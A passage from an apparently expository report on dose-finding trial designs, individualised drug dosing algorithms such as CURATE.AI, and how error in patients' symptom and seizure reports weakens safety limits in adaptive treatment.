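| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 of 9 | 0.222 | Up |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 of 6 | 0.500 | Down |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 of 12 | 0.333 | Stay |

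If the trial ends here, dose 2 is the maximum tolerated dose, because its toxicity rate is closest to 30%. Under the 3+3 rule, the trial would have stopped after the fourth cohort with the same dose chosen. Only 12 patients would have been treated instead of 21, with three toxicities instead of seven, but the investigators would have thought that dose 2 harms about one patient in six.

After the fifth cohort, BOIN assigned three people to dose 3, which had already harmed two of the three patients who took it, because the decision depended only on the results at dose 2. A separate rule removes a dose, and all higher ones, if at least three patients have taken it and the probability that its toxicity rate exceeds the target is above 95%. If every rate is assumed equally likely at the start, two toxicities in three patients give a probability of 92%, so dose 3 stayed available. It would have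 been removed if all three patients had had toxicities.

Overdose control withholds a dose if there is more than a 25% probability that it is too high, while BOIN's removal rule allows a dose until that probability reaches 95%. BOIN protects patients mostly through its ordinary rule for lowering the dose. The FDA designated BOIN fit for purpose as a dose-finding method in 2021.

None of these probabilities limits how many people take a new dose before the first result is known. In 2006, six healthy volunteers received the antibody TGN1412 minutes apart, before any of them had reacted to it, and all six became critically ill within hours. Regulators may therefore require investigators to observe the first patient in a cohort before treating the others.

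### Comparisons with the 3+3 rule

The newer designs generally perform better in simulations. *Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies*, a paper on a kidney disease, reports 10,000 simulated trials for each of four sets of true toxicity rates. In the first set, the four doses had rates of 0%, 30%, 40% and 60%. The continual reassessment method chose the dose with the 30% rate in 62% of trials, while the 3+3 rule chose it in 35%. The 3+3 rule chose the dose with no toxicity in half of its trials, which might lead a company to develop a drug at an ineffective dose.

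In the same results, however, the continual reassessment method chose a dose above the target in 27% of the trials, compared with 15% for the 3+3 rule. It was still more accurate overall because it chose a dose below the target far less often. In a simulated trial of drug combinations, described in *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method*, the 3+3 rule did worse on safety too, recommending an unsafe combination 31% of the time, compared with 21% for a version of the continual reassessment method. The 3+3 rule usually needed fewer patients, though.

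The continual reassessment method's advantage over the 3+3 rule can disappear when there are few doses to choose from. In *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, Hinsley simulated trials with three doses and up to 18 patients. The 3+3 rule found the right dose 46% of the time on average. The continual reassessment method found it between 36% and 49% of the time, depending on the cohort size and the skeleton (the initial guess of each dose's probability of toxicity). With so few patients, a poor initial guess has a lasting effect.

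Real trials are harder to interpret because nobody knows the true toxicity rates. *Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications* cites a reanalysis of 22 completed 3+3 trials, in which BOIN would have chosen the published dose 64% of the time and the continual reassessment method 55%. The reanalysis shows how often the choice of design matters, but not which design was right. James, Symeonides and colleagues (2016), in *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology*, reran a trial of the drug AZD3514 with the 3+3 rule and with six skeletons. All of them found the same maximum tolerated dose, but with every skeleton, fewer patients received doses that were too low or too toxic than with the 3+3 rule.

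A 2016 review by Van Brummelen and colleagues, summarised in *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials*, compared 11 completed model-based trials with 161 rule-based ones. The model-based trials were shorter, needed fewer patients and had a lower percentage of toxicities. However, 11 trials is a small sample, and the teams that chose a model may have had other advantages, such as more statistical help or a safer drug.

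Comparing toxicity rates between designs can also mislead. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) points out that the continual reassessment method usually aims for a toxicity rate of 20% to 30%, whereas the 3+3 rule typically settles on a dose that harmed one patient in six. More toxicity under the continual reassessment method may simply mean that it reached its target. The paper's review of 256 cancer trials published from 2020 to 2022 found that about 74% of dose-escalation trials still used the 3+3 rule and about 10% used a model. Roughly half never reached a maximum tolerated dose, so for many modern drugs toxicity does not determine the dose.

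### Toxicity that appears late

All these designs count toxicities within a fixed window, typically the first 28-day cycle. This suits chemotherapy whose side effects appear within days. Targeted drugs, which block a molecule the tumour depends on, are often taken for months, and their side effects may appear after the window ends.

Suppose a drug causes a severe side effect in 10% of the remaining patients in every cycle. A dose-finding trial with a 30% target that counts only first-cycle side effects would record a rate of 10% and raise the dose. But after six cycles at the original dose, 47% of patients would have had the side effect. *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies* lists a longer observation window among the proposed remedies, but a six-month window would mean waiting six months after each cohort.

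TITE-BOIN, a version of BOIN, shortens the wait by giving partial credit for unfinished observation. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues reproduce its rules for a 20% toxicity target. If nine patients have taken a dose, one has had a toxicity and three are still under observation, the trial may move to the next higher dose once those three have together completed at least 0.77 of one observation window. With a 28-day window, three patients observed for seven days each have completed 21/28 = 0.75, so the trial stays at the same dose. One day later the total is 24/28 = 0.86, and the trial can move up. If more than half of the patients at a dose are still under observation, the trial usually pauses enrolling until more results arrive.

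A week without toxicity is reassuring only if some toxicities would have appeared by then. If nearly all of them occur in the fourth week, the three patients have provided almost no information, and the trial raises the dose too early. Counting partial observation also misses any toxicity that begins after the observation window ends.

### From the highest tolerable dose to the best one

A targeted drug may stop becoming more effective once it has blocked most of its target, while its side effects keep increasing with the dose. The maximum tolerated dose is then more harmful than a lower dose but no more effective. FDA's *Project Optimus*, a programme to change how companies choose cancer doses, encourages them to compare several doses in randomised trials as early in development as possible. FDA's final guidance, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products*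 (2024), covers the period before a company applies for approval because, FDA warns, leaving the comparison until later may expose many patients to a poorly tolerated dose.

Pharmacy Times (2025) gives the lung cancer drug tarlatamab as an example of the new approach. The drug's main trial (Ahn et al., 2023) randomly assigned patients to 10 or 100 milligrams. Tumours shrank in 40% of patients on the lower dose and 32% on the higher one, and the FDA approved 10 milligrams.

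A traditional trial aims for a toxicity rate of 30%, so a dose that harms only 10% of patients gives investigators a reason to raise the dose. The new approach treats 30% as an upper limit, and investigators choose among the doses below it by how well they work and how patients feel on them, based partly on patients' own reports. Some extensions of BOIN use a score that combines benefit and toxicity, so somebody has to decide how much tumour shrinkage is worth one severe side effect. The FDA acknowledges that the best way to run randomised dose comparisons is still unknown, especially for drug combinations.

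### Dosing one patient from blood levels

Even a well-chosen dose for a group suits some of its members badly. *Personalised, Rational, Efficacy-Driven Cancer Drug Dosing via an Artificial Intelligence SystEm (PRECISE)* (Tan, Teo and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that patients differ four- to tenfold in how fast they clear cancer drugs. Where a blood test can measure the drug, clinicians can adjust each patient's dose.

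Vancomycin, an antibiotic for serious infections, can damage the kidneys. Hospitals increasingly aim for a total exposure over 24 hours, called the AUC, of 400 to 600 milligram-hours per litre. With steady dosing,

AUC = daily dose / clearance.

A patient whose clearance is 4 litres an hour needs 2,000 milligrams a day for an AUC of 500. If clearance is actually 6 litres an hour, that dose gives an AUC of only 333, and the patient needs 3,000 milligrams. Model-informed dosing software starts from the clearance expected for someone of the patient's age, weight and kidney function, then revises the estimate after each blood test, as *Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Modelling for Precision Dosing of Immunosuppressants* explains. A patient whose clearance is far from the expected value may get the wrong dose until the first results arrive.

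In *Prospective evaluation of individualized vancomycin dosing based on a population pharmacokinetic model*, 69% of 26 patients on individualised doses reached the target range, compared with 8% of 24 on standard doses. The individualised group received a median of 3 grams a day instead of 2, so much of the improvement may have come from giving more of the drug, and a higher standard dose could have done the same. Two patients in the individualised group and none in the standard group went above the range, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Prospective validation of a model-informed precision dosing tool for vancomycin treatment*, Kalamees, Soeorg and colleagues (2024) found a smaller improvement in newborns, with 62% on target using the software compared with 37% of earlier patients, and no difference in side effects.

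Reaching a target drug level matters only if it leads to fewer failed treatments or damaged kidneys. *Impact of model-informed precision dosing in adults receiving vancomycin via continuous infusion*, the plan for a randomised trial in two Belgian hospitals, says that solid evidence of such benefits is lacking, but the trial's main outcome is again the share of patients at the target level. *Transplant Trial Watch* reviews a randomised trial in 96 kidney recipients of dosing for tacrolimus, a drug that prevents the immune system from rejecting a transplant. Dosing with a Bayesian model got more patients to the target level but made no difference to clinical outcomes.

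Khong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Tacrolimus dosing in liver transplant recipients using phenotypic personalized medicine*, used a much simpler rule:

next dose = current dose × (desired level / current level).

For a patient taking 4 milligrams of tacrolimus, with a level of 6 nanograms per millilitre and a target of 9, the rule would raise the dose to 6 milligrams. It assumes that a milligram will have the same effect tomorrow as today. If the patient also starts a drug that halves the clearance of tacrolimus, the level could rise to 18. The formula does not account for other drugs, so the clinical team set limits on the dose and a clinician reviewed every recommendation.

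The trial randomised 62 people, of whom 56 completed it. With the formula, blood levels were more than 2 nanograms per millilitre outside the target range on 24% of days, compared with 38% when clinicians chose the dose (difference 14 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 1.5 to 26.7). Clinicians accepted all 223 recommendations. Most of the improvement came from less underdosing. Levels above the range were slightly, but not significantly, more common with the formula, which suggests that clinicians had tended to choose low doses and the formula did not.

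Six patients in each group had a rejection episode. Patients dosed by the formula went home after a median of 10 days instead of 15, but the researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, and the clinicians who decided on discharge knew which group each patient was in. The lead investigator also generated the randomisation sequence, so allocation may not have been fully concealed.

### CURATE.AI

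CURATE.AI, a system from the National University of Singapore, tries to learn how an individual responds to different doses. It fits a curve to that patient's results alone:

response = *x*₀ + *x*₁*c* + *x*₂*c*²,

where *c* is the dose. Three unknown numbers require at least three different doses, so unlike the tacrolimus formula, CURATE.AI has to explore.

Tan and colleagues planned a trial of the system in people with advanced cancer who were taking capecitabine, a chemotherapy tablet. The response was the level of a tumour marker, a substance in the blood that tends to rise as the cancer grows. The system could recommend only 50% to 100% of the standard dose, and the doctor could narrow that range for each patient. After a serious toxicity outside the blood system, the next recommended dose had to be lower. The doctor could overrule any recommendation.

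Those limits protect against too much chemotherapy but less well against too little, since a patient's cancer may progress on half the dose. Each three-week cycle provides one measurement, so calibration takes at least nine weeks, during which the tumour may change for reasons unrelated to the dose.

The curve is also sensitive to measurement error. Suppose the marker is 80 at half the standard dose, 60 at three-quarters and 64 at the full dose. The curve is lowest at 83% of the standard dose, so that appears to be the best dose. If the last reading had been 56, the best dose would appear to be 94%. A curve with three unknowns passes exactly through any three points, so you can't tell from the fit whether one of them is wrong.

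NUS Medicine's *Right patient, right dose, right time* (2025) describes a trial of ten patients in which doctors accepted 97.2% of the recommended doses. Some patients received doses about 20% lower on average. The acceptance rate shows that doctors were willing to use the system, but without a comparison group, the trial can't show whether the lower doses controlled the cancer equally well.

Testing different doses proved difficult when researchers tried CURATE.AI on common chronic diseases. In *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes*, Sumner, Motani and colleagues (2026) hoped to recruit 40 people but found 18. Only three completed calibration, mainly because doctors had no reason to change the dose of a patient whose condition was stable. The system produced usable recommendations for two of those three. One was a 30-year-old man with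 high blood pressure. When the researchers combined his home and clinic readings, the system recommended 7.5 milligrams of amlodipine, the dose his doctor prescribed. When they used only average arterial pressure from the clinic, it recommended 10 milligrams at three of four visits.

### Who bears the risk

People who join a first trial of a cancer drug have usually run out of standard treatments. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* notes that cautious escalation may leave many of them on doses that later prove too low to work. In the rViscumin trial, the first ten patients took between 10 and 3,200 nanograms per kilogram, and the final dose was 5,600. Patients who join later are more likely to get an effective dose, but also to suffer a toxicity. Most of the knowledge gained from both early and late patients benefits other people.

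A patient whose dose is being tuned bears the risk of each trial dose but may also benefit from the result. That makes exploration easier to justify if the patient has time to use what the algorithm learns. Nine weeks of calibration is short for someone who will take a drug for 20 years. For someone with advanced cancer, it may be a large part of the time the drug will work, and the best dose may have changed by the end.

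When a dose-finding trial ends without a clear answer, the next trial can still build on its data. Data from a failed personal calibration are of little use to others, because the dose-response curve was meant to describe only that patient, who has taken doses chosen partly to learn something and has gained nothing from them.

### A group's probability as a limit for one person

A toxicity rate of 30% can reflect very different individual risks. Every patient may have a 30% chance of toxicity, or 30 patients in 100 may have a trait that makes toxicity certain while the other 70 have no risk. A trial that gives each patient one cycle produces the same count in both cases.

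Capecitabine comes closer to the second case than most drugs do, because some people inherit a shortage of the enzyme that breaks it down and can die from an ordinary dose. A rate of harm measured in a group of people with and without the shortage should not be used as the safety limit for a patient known to have it. If nothing relevant is known about a patient, that rate may be the best estimate available, and a doctor can reasonably use it to choose the first dose.

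Repeated treatment helps show whether all patients have the same risk of toxicity or the risk depends on a fixed trait. Among patients who had no toxicity in the first cycle, 30% would have it in the second if everyone's risk were the same and independent each time, but none would if the risk depended entirely on a fixed trait. A patient's own history should therefore gradually replace the group's rate, as personal dosing tries to do.

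A limit on the probability of harm also has to state the period it covers. If each of an insulin pump's 288 daily decisions had a 0.1% chance of causing harm, independently of the others, the patient would have a 25% chance of harm every day. SafeOpt's guarantee covers a whole run, but a pump or a brain stimulator may run for years, so the limit for such a device would have to be a rate over time, such as episodes of severe low blood sugar per patient-year.

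The severity of a harm matters as much as its probability, but most dose-finding trials count a few days of severe tiredness the same as permanent nerve damage. MT-BOIN, another extension that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe, sets a separate target rate for each kind of toxicity. Investigators could accept a 30% rate of severe but reversible effects and a 5% rate of lasting ones, and the trial would move to a higher dose only if both rates were low enough.

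In a dose-finding trial, clinicians and statisticians usually choose the target probability of harm, and the same target applies to every patient. In personal dosing, the limit could depend on how much risk each patient is willing to take. A patient with no other treatment may accept a 30% chance of a week in hospital, while someone whose work depends on steady hands may refuse a 10% chance of numb fingers.

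## How error in patients' reports weakens a safety limit

Clinicians learn about numb fingers, nausea and low mood mainly by asking the patient, so a limit on such a side effect is in practice a limit on the score the patient reports. The same patient at the same treatment setting may report a 3 one day and a 5 the next. An algorithm that treats every score as exact will sometimes class a harmful setting as safe.

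A patient may rate discomfort by marking a line from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst imaginable), with a safety constraint of 4 or less. The true score for a setting is the average of the ratings the patient would give if they rated it many times under the same conditions. The chance that a setting with a true score of 5 wrongly passes depends on how far single reports stray from the true score.

### Reliability and measurement error

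*Measurement properties of the Western Ontario Shoulder Instability Index in Dutch patients* defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between patients. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually treat 0.7 or more as adequate. They estimate it by asking patients the same question twice while their condition is stable.

The standard error of measurement (SEM) turns reliability into points on the scale. *Structural and Psychometric Properties of Neck Pain Questionnaires Through Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* gives the formula

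SEM = SD × √(1 − *R*),

where SD is the standard deviation of scores across patients and *R* is the reliability. With an SD of 2 and a reliability of 0.8, the SEM is 2 × √0.2, or about 0.89 points.

For a safety limit, the SEM is more useful than reliability, because reliability also depends on who took part in the study. If the researchers had recruited patients with more similar scores, with an SD of 1.2, the same error of 0.89 would give a reliability of only 0.44, even though each report would be just as precise.

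Two further measures concern changes in score. The minimal detectable change is the smallest difference between two reports that is unlikely to be error alone:

1.96 × √2 × SEM ≈ 2.5 points.

The √2 accounts for the error in both reports. A patient who scores 3 on one setting and 5 on the next may therefore feel the same on both. In *PROMIS® Health Organization (PHO) 2020 Conference Toward Patient-Centered Care*, Terwee, Peipert and colleagues (2020) define the minimal important difference as the smallest change that patients, on average, consider important.

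If the important difference here is 1 point, the patient can get noticeably worse without it showing in a comparison of one report from each setting. What matters to a patient does not depend on how noisy the questionnaire is, although *Minimal Clinically Important Difference of Scales Reported in Stroke Trials* states that a valid important difference should be at least as large as the detectable change. When the important difference is smaller than the detectable change, the questionnaire is too imprecise to use only once on each setting. Averaging seven reports on each setting would bring the detectable change just below 1 point.

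Questionnaires can detect smaller changes in a group's average than in one patient's score. *Measurement properties of the USER-Participation Restriction subscale and PROMIS® Ability to Participate* divides the smallest change detectable in one patient by the square root of the number of patients, so 100 patients could reveal an average change of 0.25 points. A trial can therefore show that a treatment is tolerable on average even if its questionnaire is too imprecise to show whether an individual patient tolerates it.

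A reliability of 0.8 is realistic for questions about side effects. In *Reliability and validity of PRO-CTCAE® daily reporting with a 24-hour recall period*, Lee, Basch and colleagues (2023) asked 113 people in cancer treatment to rate 14 side effects every day by automated telephone call, then compared answers from consecutive days. The median reliability of the 27 questions was 0.76 in the first week and 0.84 in the third. The reliability of single questions ranged from 0.36 for the severity of vomiting to 0.97 for mouth or throat sores. The low figure for vomiting partly reflects real change, since people vomit on some days and not on others. Memory can raise the estimate, because a patient who repeats yesterday's answer looks consistent even if that answer is inaccurate.

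### The chance of passing a harmful setting

A setting with a true score of 5 is 1 point, or 1.12 standard errors, above the limit of 4. If errors follow a normal curve, the patient will rate it 4 or less 13% of the time. The mean of four independent reports has a standard error of 0.89/√4, or 0.45, so it would be 4 or less about 1% of the time. If the question were as unreliable as the one on vomiting, the patient would rate the setting 4 or less in a single report 27% of the time.

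A setting exactly at the limit passes half the time, however many of the patient's reports the algorithm averages. To reduce that chance to 5%, the algorithm needs a guard margin of 1.645 standard errors below the limit. With one report, it then accepts only scores of about 2.5 or less. Averaging four reports halves the margin and raises the cut-off to 3.25. The margin serves the same purpose as the confidence bounds in safe Bayesian optimisation.

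| True discomfort | One report, 4 or less | Mean of four, 4 or less | One report, 2.5 or less | Mean of four, 3.25 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | over 99% | 71% | over 99% |
| 3 | 87% | 99% | 29% | 71% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 13% | 1% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

The margin rules out some settings that the patient would tolerate. With one report and a cut-off of 2.5, the algorithm rejects a setting with a true score of 3, which is tolerable, about 71% of the time. The patient therefore loses the most effective settings if they also cause mild discomfort, as often happens with stimulation.

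The margin matters more when an algorithm tests many settings, because each test is another chance for a harmful setting to pass. If an algorithm tries 20 settings that all have a true score of 5 and accepts any report of 4 or less, the chance that at least one passes is 94%. Lowering the cut-off to 2.5 reduces that chance to about 5%.

These figures assume the same error everywhere on the scale. *Assessing the measurement properties of PROMIS Computer Adaptive Tests* explains that older questionnaires have a single SEM for all scores, while newer ones have a separate error for each score because precision varies along the scale. For a safety limit, researchers need to know the error near the limit, because an average over all patients, many of whom may have little discomfort, could be misleading.

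### Repeating a test that may be harmful

Averaging several reports of discomfort makes the limit more certain, but each report requires exposing the patient again to a setting that may be harmful. Halving the error of a single report takes four exposures. By contrast, a laboratory can run the same blood sample through an analyser twice without any further effect on the patient.

An algorithm can avoid some of this by stopping early, for example by abandoning a setting after any report of 7 or more. A setting exactly at the limit would produce such a report less than once in 1,000 tests, so the rule would almost never reject an acceptable setting. On the first test, it would catch a setting with a true score of 8 87% of the time, but a setting with a true score of 5 only about 1% of the time. The patient would therefore still have to repeat settings that are slightly too strong.

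Repeats also help only if their errors are independent. A fuller description of a report is

report = true score + *b* + *d* + *e*,

where *b* is a bias that stays the same every time, *d* is an error shared by all the reports on one day, and *e* is fresh noise in each report. Averaging reduces only *e* within a day. Averaging over several days also reduces *d*, but nothing the patient repeats will reduce *b*.

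Averaging reports makes the result worse if the bias is large enough. If a patient who hopes to stay in a study understates discomfort by 1.5 points, a setting with a true score of 5 produces reports that average 3.5. The setting then passes the safety check 71% of the time based on one report and 87% of the time based on the mean of four.

### Recall

Many questionnaires ask patients to sum up the past week in one number. *Smartphone-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment of Pain in Older Adults* (Lukkahatai, Benjasirisan and colleagues, 2026) compared weekly recall with phone reports made three times a day by 211 people with chronic back pain. Patients remembered their pain as more intense than they had reported during the week, but remembered less interference with their activities and enjoyment of life. An algorithm that relied on weekly recall would be too cautious about pain intensity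 and not cautious enough about how much pain interfered with the patient's life.

Weekly recall is also a poor check on a limit that has to hold every day, because it can hide a bad day. *Comparison of weekly and daily recall of pain as an endpoint* found that, in a large prostate cancer trial, weekly ratings were higher than the average of the daily ratings but lower than the worst of them. The differences were small for the group, but a patient with six days at 2 and one at 6 might give a weekly rating of 3, which is within a limit of 4 even though one day was well above it.

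Shortening the recall period helps but does not solve the problem. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* describes studies in which patients rated their pain minute by minute during a colonoscopy. Their later rating of the whole procedure depended strongly on the worst moment and the last one. The same effect appears when people summarise a single day. If a stimulator tries several currents in an hour and the patient then rates the whole hour, the last current will have too much influence on the rating. Asking patients how they feel at that moment avoids this, provided they answer while the current being tested is still on.

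### Expectation

People who expect a side effect are more likely to feel it, which researchers call the nocebo effect. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect in 60 people who had stopped taking statins, which lower cholesterol, because of side effects. Each person received 12 monthly bottles in random order, four with a statin, four with identical placebo tablets and four empty. They rated their symptoms from 0 to 100 every day.

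Symptom scores averaged 8.0 out of 100 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. The increase on placebo was about 90% of the increase on the statin. On a 10-point scale, the placebo increase would be about 0.7 points, close to the standard error of a single report in the worked example. Averaging months of daily reports did not remove this increase, because expectation raised the score whenever the patient took a tablet.

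Starting and stopping treatment did not reveal the cause of the symptoms either. Symptoms began just as strongly on placebo as on the statin, and within three days of stopping they had fallen by more than half on 60% of occasions with placebo and 50% with the statin. An algorithm has the same kind of evidence when discomfort appears after it raises a current and fades after it lowers the current. To separate the effect of the current from the effect of the patient's expectation, it would need periods in which the patient does not know whether the current has changed.

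These participants already believed that statins harmed them, so the nocebo effect may be smaller in other people. The pooled result is also a poor guide to individuals' nocebo effects. Howard and colleagues had planned to calculate each person's nocebo ratio, but some ratios were so extreme that the average had a confidence interval from −62 to 67. Even so, half the participants were taking statins again six months after the trial.

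Expectation also affects people with brain stimulators. According to *Role of expectations in clinical outcomes after deep brain stimulation*, patients with Parkinson's disease performed 11.3% better on movement tests when they knew the stimulator was on than when they did not. In *Expectation Modulates the Effect of Deep Brain Stimulation*, Keitel, Ferrea and colleagues (2013) gave 24 patients positive, negative or neutral suggestions about what the stimulation would do, and the suggestions changed its effect. In *Examining the Interactions Between Expectations and tDCS Effects*, a study of weak current through the scalp, at least 75% of every group reported a side effect, including those given sham stimulation. Sham stimulation often starts with a brief real current, so expectation may not explain all of those side effects.

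When patients expect harm, the nocebo effect can make a harmless setting look harmful, and they may lose a useful treatment. Hope is more dangerous because it can make a harmful setting look tolerable. Clinicians cannot avoid creating some expectation of harm, because patients have a right to know the risks. In an early experiment described in *The Nocebo Effect*, 7 of 15 patients who were warned that a lumbar puncture might cause a headache had one, compared with none of the 13 who were not warned.

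Discomfort caused by expectation is real, and a patient who wants to stop should be able to. But the algorithm attributes the discomfort to a current that did not cause it, and may go on avoiding that current for months.

### Changes in how a person uses the scale

Safe optimisation compares this week's scores with last week's, which works only if a 4 keeps its meaning. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, question this assumption. They describe several ways in which answers can change while the patient's condition does not:

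- People often report stronger symptoms at the start of a study than later.
- After a severe experience, such as intense pain, they may give lower scores to milder ones.
- Repeated questions can change how they understand a word such as "anxious".
- They may pay less attention as the questions become familiar.

In a survey of 706 adults, response times fell by 32% within a week. Practice could explain that drop. In another study, however, the share of answers given too fast to be careful rose from 3% to 8% over 49 questionnaires. Stone and colleagues argue that researchers rarely check for these problems, not that every study has them.

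*First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* (Blozis, 2024) also describes more extreme first answers. High first scores are a particular problem for an algorithm that starts with weak settings and works upwards, because the patient rates the weak settings when scores run high and the strong ones after scores have drifted down. If the drift reaches 1 point, a strong setting with a true score of 5 will average 4 and pass half the time. Retesting a familiar setting every few days would show whether its score had changed, but the clinician would still have to decide whether the scale or the patient had changed.

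Where an independent measurement exists, comparing patients' reports with it can show whether the error in them changes over time. *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior* compared people's reports of activity and sitting with readings from a motion sensor. The gap between report and sensor changed over the week when the questions covered a stretch of time, but the study found no such change when they covered roughly the present moment. This is another reason to ask about the present, although no sensor can check reports of discomfort in the same way.

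### Side effects that arrive late

A patient's report can be accurate but come too early to capture a side effect. In DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder, dizziness or irritability may appear while the programmer is adjusting the current, but sleep problems and hypomania (an abnormally elevated mood) can take days to weeks to appear, according to *Telemedicine in patients with obsessive–compulsive disorder after deep brain stimulation*. A patient who rates a new setting 2 out of 10 after an hour may be describing that hour accurately. Ten more ratings that afternoon would make the score more precise, but they wouldn't show whether problems will appear the following week.

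Late effects are also easy to blame on the wrong cause. *When battery exhaustion lets the lame walk* describes a man whose stimulator was set too high after surgery and left him unable to walk. For years his doctors thought this was the progress of his disease. They recognised the cause only when the battery ran out and he could walk again. His symptoms were obvious, so better questionnaires would not have helped. A planned period at a lower current might have helped by testing whether the stimulator was the cause.

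### Good days and bad days

A patient who has slept badly or had an argument may rate every setting worse that day. Nagrale and colleagues point out that outside events can dominate reports of mood and compulsive symptoms, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that patients' response to stimulation can depend on their state. An algorithm that tested one setting in a good week and another in a bad week might attribute the difference in ratings to the settings.

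The usual model of independent noise treats four reports from one good day as four separate pieces of evidence. Suppose instead that half of the error variance is shared by all reports on the same day. The standard error of the mean of *n* reports from that day is then

SEM × √((1 + (*n* − 1) × 0.5) / *n*).

For four reports, this gives 0.71 instead of 0.45. The chance of passing a setting with a true score of 5 is then 8%, compared with 1% under the independent model. Even an unlimited number of reports would only lower it to about 6%, because they would all come from the same day. Four reports on four different days would lower it to 1%, as long as one day's mood did not carry over to the next, but the patient would have to live with the setting for longer.

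Nagrale and colleagues used a more realistic model when they simulated reaction times. They let each disturbance fade gradually over later trials, so a bad spell could last. Because new disturbances still averaged zero, a model of this kind can represent a bad week but not a patient who always plays down discomfort.

### Seizure diaries and recording devices

Patients' reports can rarely be checked directly, but in epilepsy a device can record the seizures. *Real‐world epilepsy monitoring with ultra‐long‐term subcutaneous electroencephalography* (Viana, Duun‐Henriksen and colleagues, 2025) followed ten adults who had a recorder under the scalp for up to 15 months and were asked to log their seizures in an app. The recordings contained 754 seizures. The patients had not logged 52% of them, including three of the ten convulsive seizures.

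About 28% of the diary entries made while the recorder was running had no matching seizure in the recording. Some of these entries probably reflected real seizures, because the recorder covered only one side of the head. Most of the unmatched entries also described seizures in which the patient stayed aware, which even a full set of scalp electrodes often misses. The recorder's count is more accurate than the diary's, but still imperfect.

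Video recording in hospital allows a stricter check of patients' reports, but over a shorter time. Zabler, Swinnen and colleagues (2024), in *High precision in epileptic seizure self-reporting with an app diary*, studied 58 patients who had at least one seizure and made at least one diary entry. The patients reported about 60% of their seizures overall, 71% of those that began when they were awake and 44% of those that began during sleep. In the app, 86% of entries matched a real seizure, compared with 67% on paper. The patients chose which to use, so the app may have attracted more careful people. Six patients made about three-quarters of the false entries on paper.

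If a rule allows a setting only when the patient has no more than six seizures a month, a patient who has 12 and logs half of them would pass. Halving the limit would correct for this only if every patient missed half of their seizures, but Viana and colleagues found that agreement between diary and recorder ranged from 0.06 to 0.98 across patients, where 1 is a perfect match. One patient logged few of their night-time seizures, so the diary suggested a strong daily rhythm that the recordings did not show.

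The share of seizures that patients fail to report may also depend on the treatment. *Modulating limbic circuits in temporal lobe epilepsy* (Kremen, Sladky and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of DBS in five people whose implants also recorded seizures. In the patients' diaries, seizures fell by 52% with continuous low-frequency stimulation and 56% with intermittent high-frequency stimulation, which was no real difference. But the recordings showed 8.2 seizures a month during waking hours at the low frequency and 11.8 at the high one. An algorithm using the diaries would have had no basis for choosing between the settings, while one using the recordings would have chosen the low frequency.

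Patients also remembered fewer words in memory tests during the high-frequency period. They may have forgotten more of their seizures then too, which would make a worse setting look as good as a better one. The study did not test this explanation. It was also small, and every patient had the low frequency first, so it cannot establish which setting is better. The patient whose diary matched the recordings most closely did not remember some of her seizures, but her husband, who was working from home during the pandemic, often logged them for her.

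Seizures are unusually hard for patients to report because they can remove awareness and memory. People are much less likely to overlook pain, so the error rates for seizure reports should not be applied to a discomfort scale. Those rates are more relevant to confusion, sleepiness or hypomania, which can also impair the judgement a patient needs to report them.

### Missing reports

In the data, an unlogged seizure looks the same as one that never happened. In *Enabling endpoint development for interventional clinical trials in individuals with Angelman syndrome*, a study of a rare genetic condition that often causes epilepsy, caregivers logged seizures in an app that had no way to confirm a seizure-free day. Of 41 participants with a history of epilepsy, 24 had no seizure reported during the study. Nobody could tell how many of the 24 had no seizures and how many had caregivers who had stopped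 using the app.

Patients often miss reports, even when they know that researchers are waiting for them. Lee and colleagues received answers from about 75% of their cancer patients for three weeks, but from only 42% on day 28. The people with back pain completed 45% of their phone reports, and the Berlin patients with adaptive DBS completed 50% to 59%. A device used for years, with no research team to send reminders, will probably receive fewer reports.

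Patients may also fail to answer because they feel unwell. For example, a patient might have discomfort of 3 on six days and 7 on four days, a true average of 4.6, but answer only on the six better days. The table shows the algorithm's result under different rules for handling the missing days.

| Treatment of the four missing days | Average | Passes a limit of 4? |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as no discomfort | 1.8 | Yes |
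| Ignore them | 3.0 | Yes |
| Count them as the worst possible | 5.8 | No |

Given the six answers, the average could be anywhere from 1.8 to 5.8, so they do not show that the setting is safe. Ignoring the missing answers is reasonable only if the patient's reasons for not answering are unrelated to how the patient feels.

Reports made after a patient has stopped treatment cause a similar error. If someone rates discomfort at 8 for ten days, turns the stimulator off and then reports 2 for the next twenty, the monthly average is 4 and the setting passes. Howard and colleagues anticipated this in the statin trial, where 26 of the 60 participants stopped at least one statin month early. To measure symptoms on tablets, they replaced the lower scores reported after stopping with estimates of what the scores would have been if the person had continued.

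If a report is missing, the algorithm should therefore treat the setting as unproven, and should not add it to the safe set or use it as a step towards a stronger one. If no report arrives within an agreed time, the device can return to the last setting the patient confirmed as tolerable and alert the clinic. It should not shut down automatically, because stopping treatment can also do harm, and a patient may be silent only because their phone is broken. A "no problems today" button would let patients report that they feel well, so the clinic could follow up those who have stopped answering.

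## Treatments steered by what patients report

Asking patients which of two settings felt better, instead of asking for a score, can reduce the error in their reports. A patient who cannot tell whether today's discomfort is a 3 or a 5 can often make that comparison.

### Choosing between two settings

The usual model gives each setting *x* a value to the patient, *f*(*x*). The patient's impression of a setting on any occasion is that value plus a random error with standard deviation *σ*, and the patient chooses the setting that leaves the better impression. The probability of choosing *a* over *b* is then

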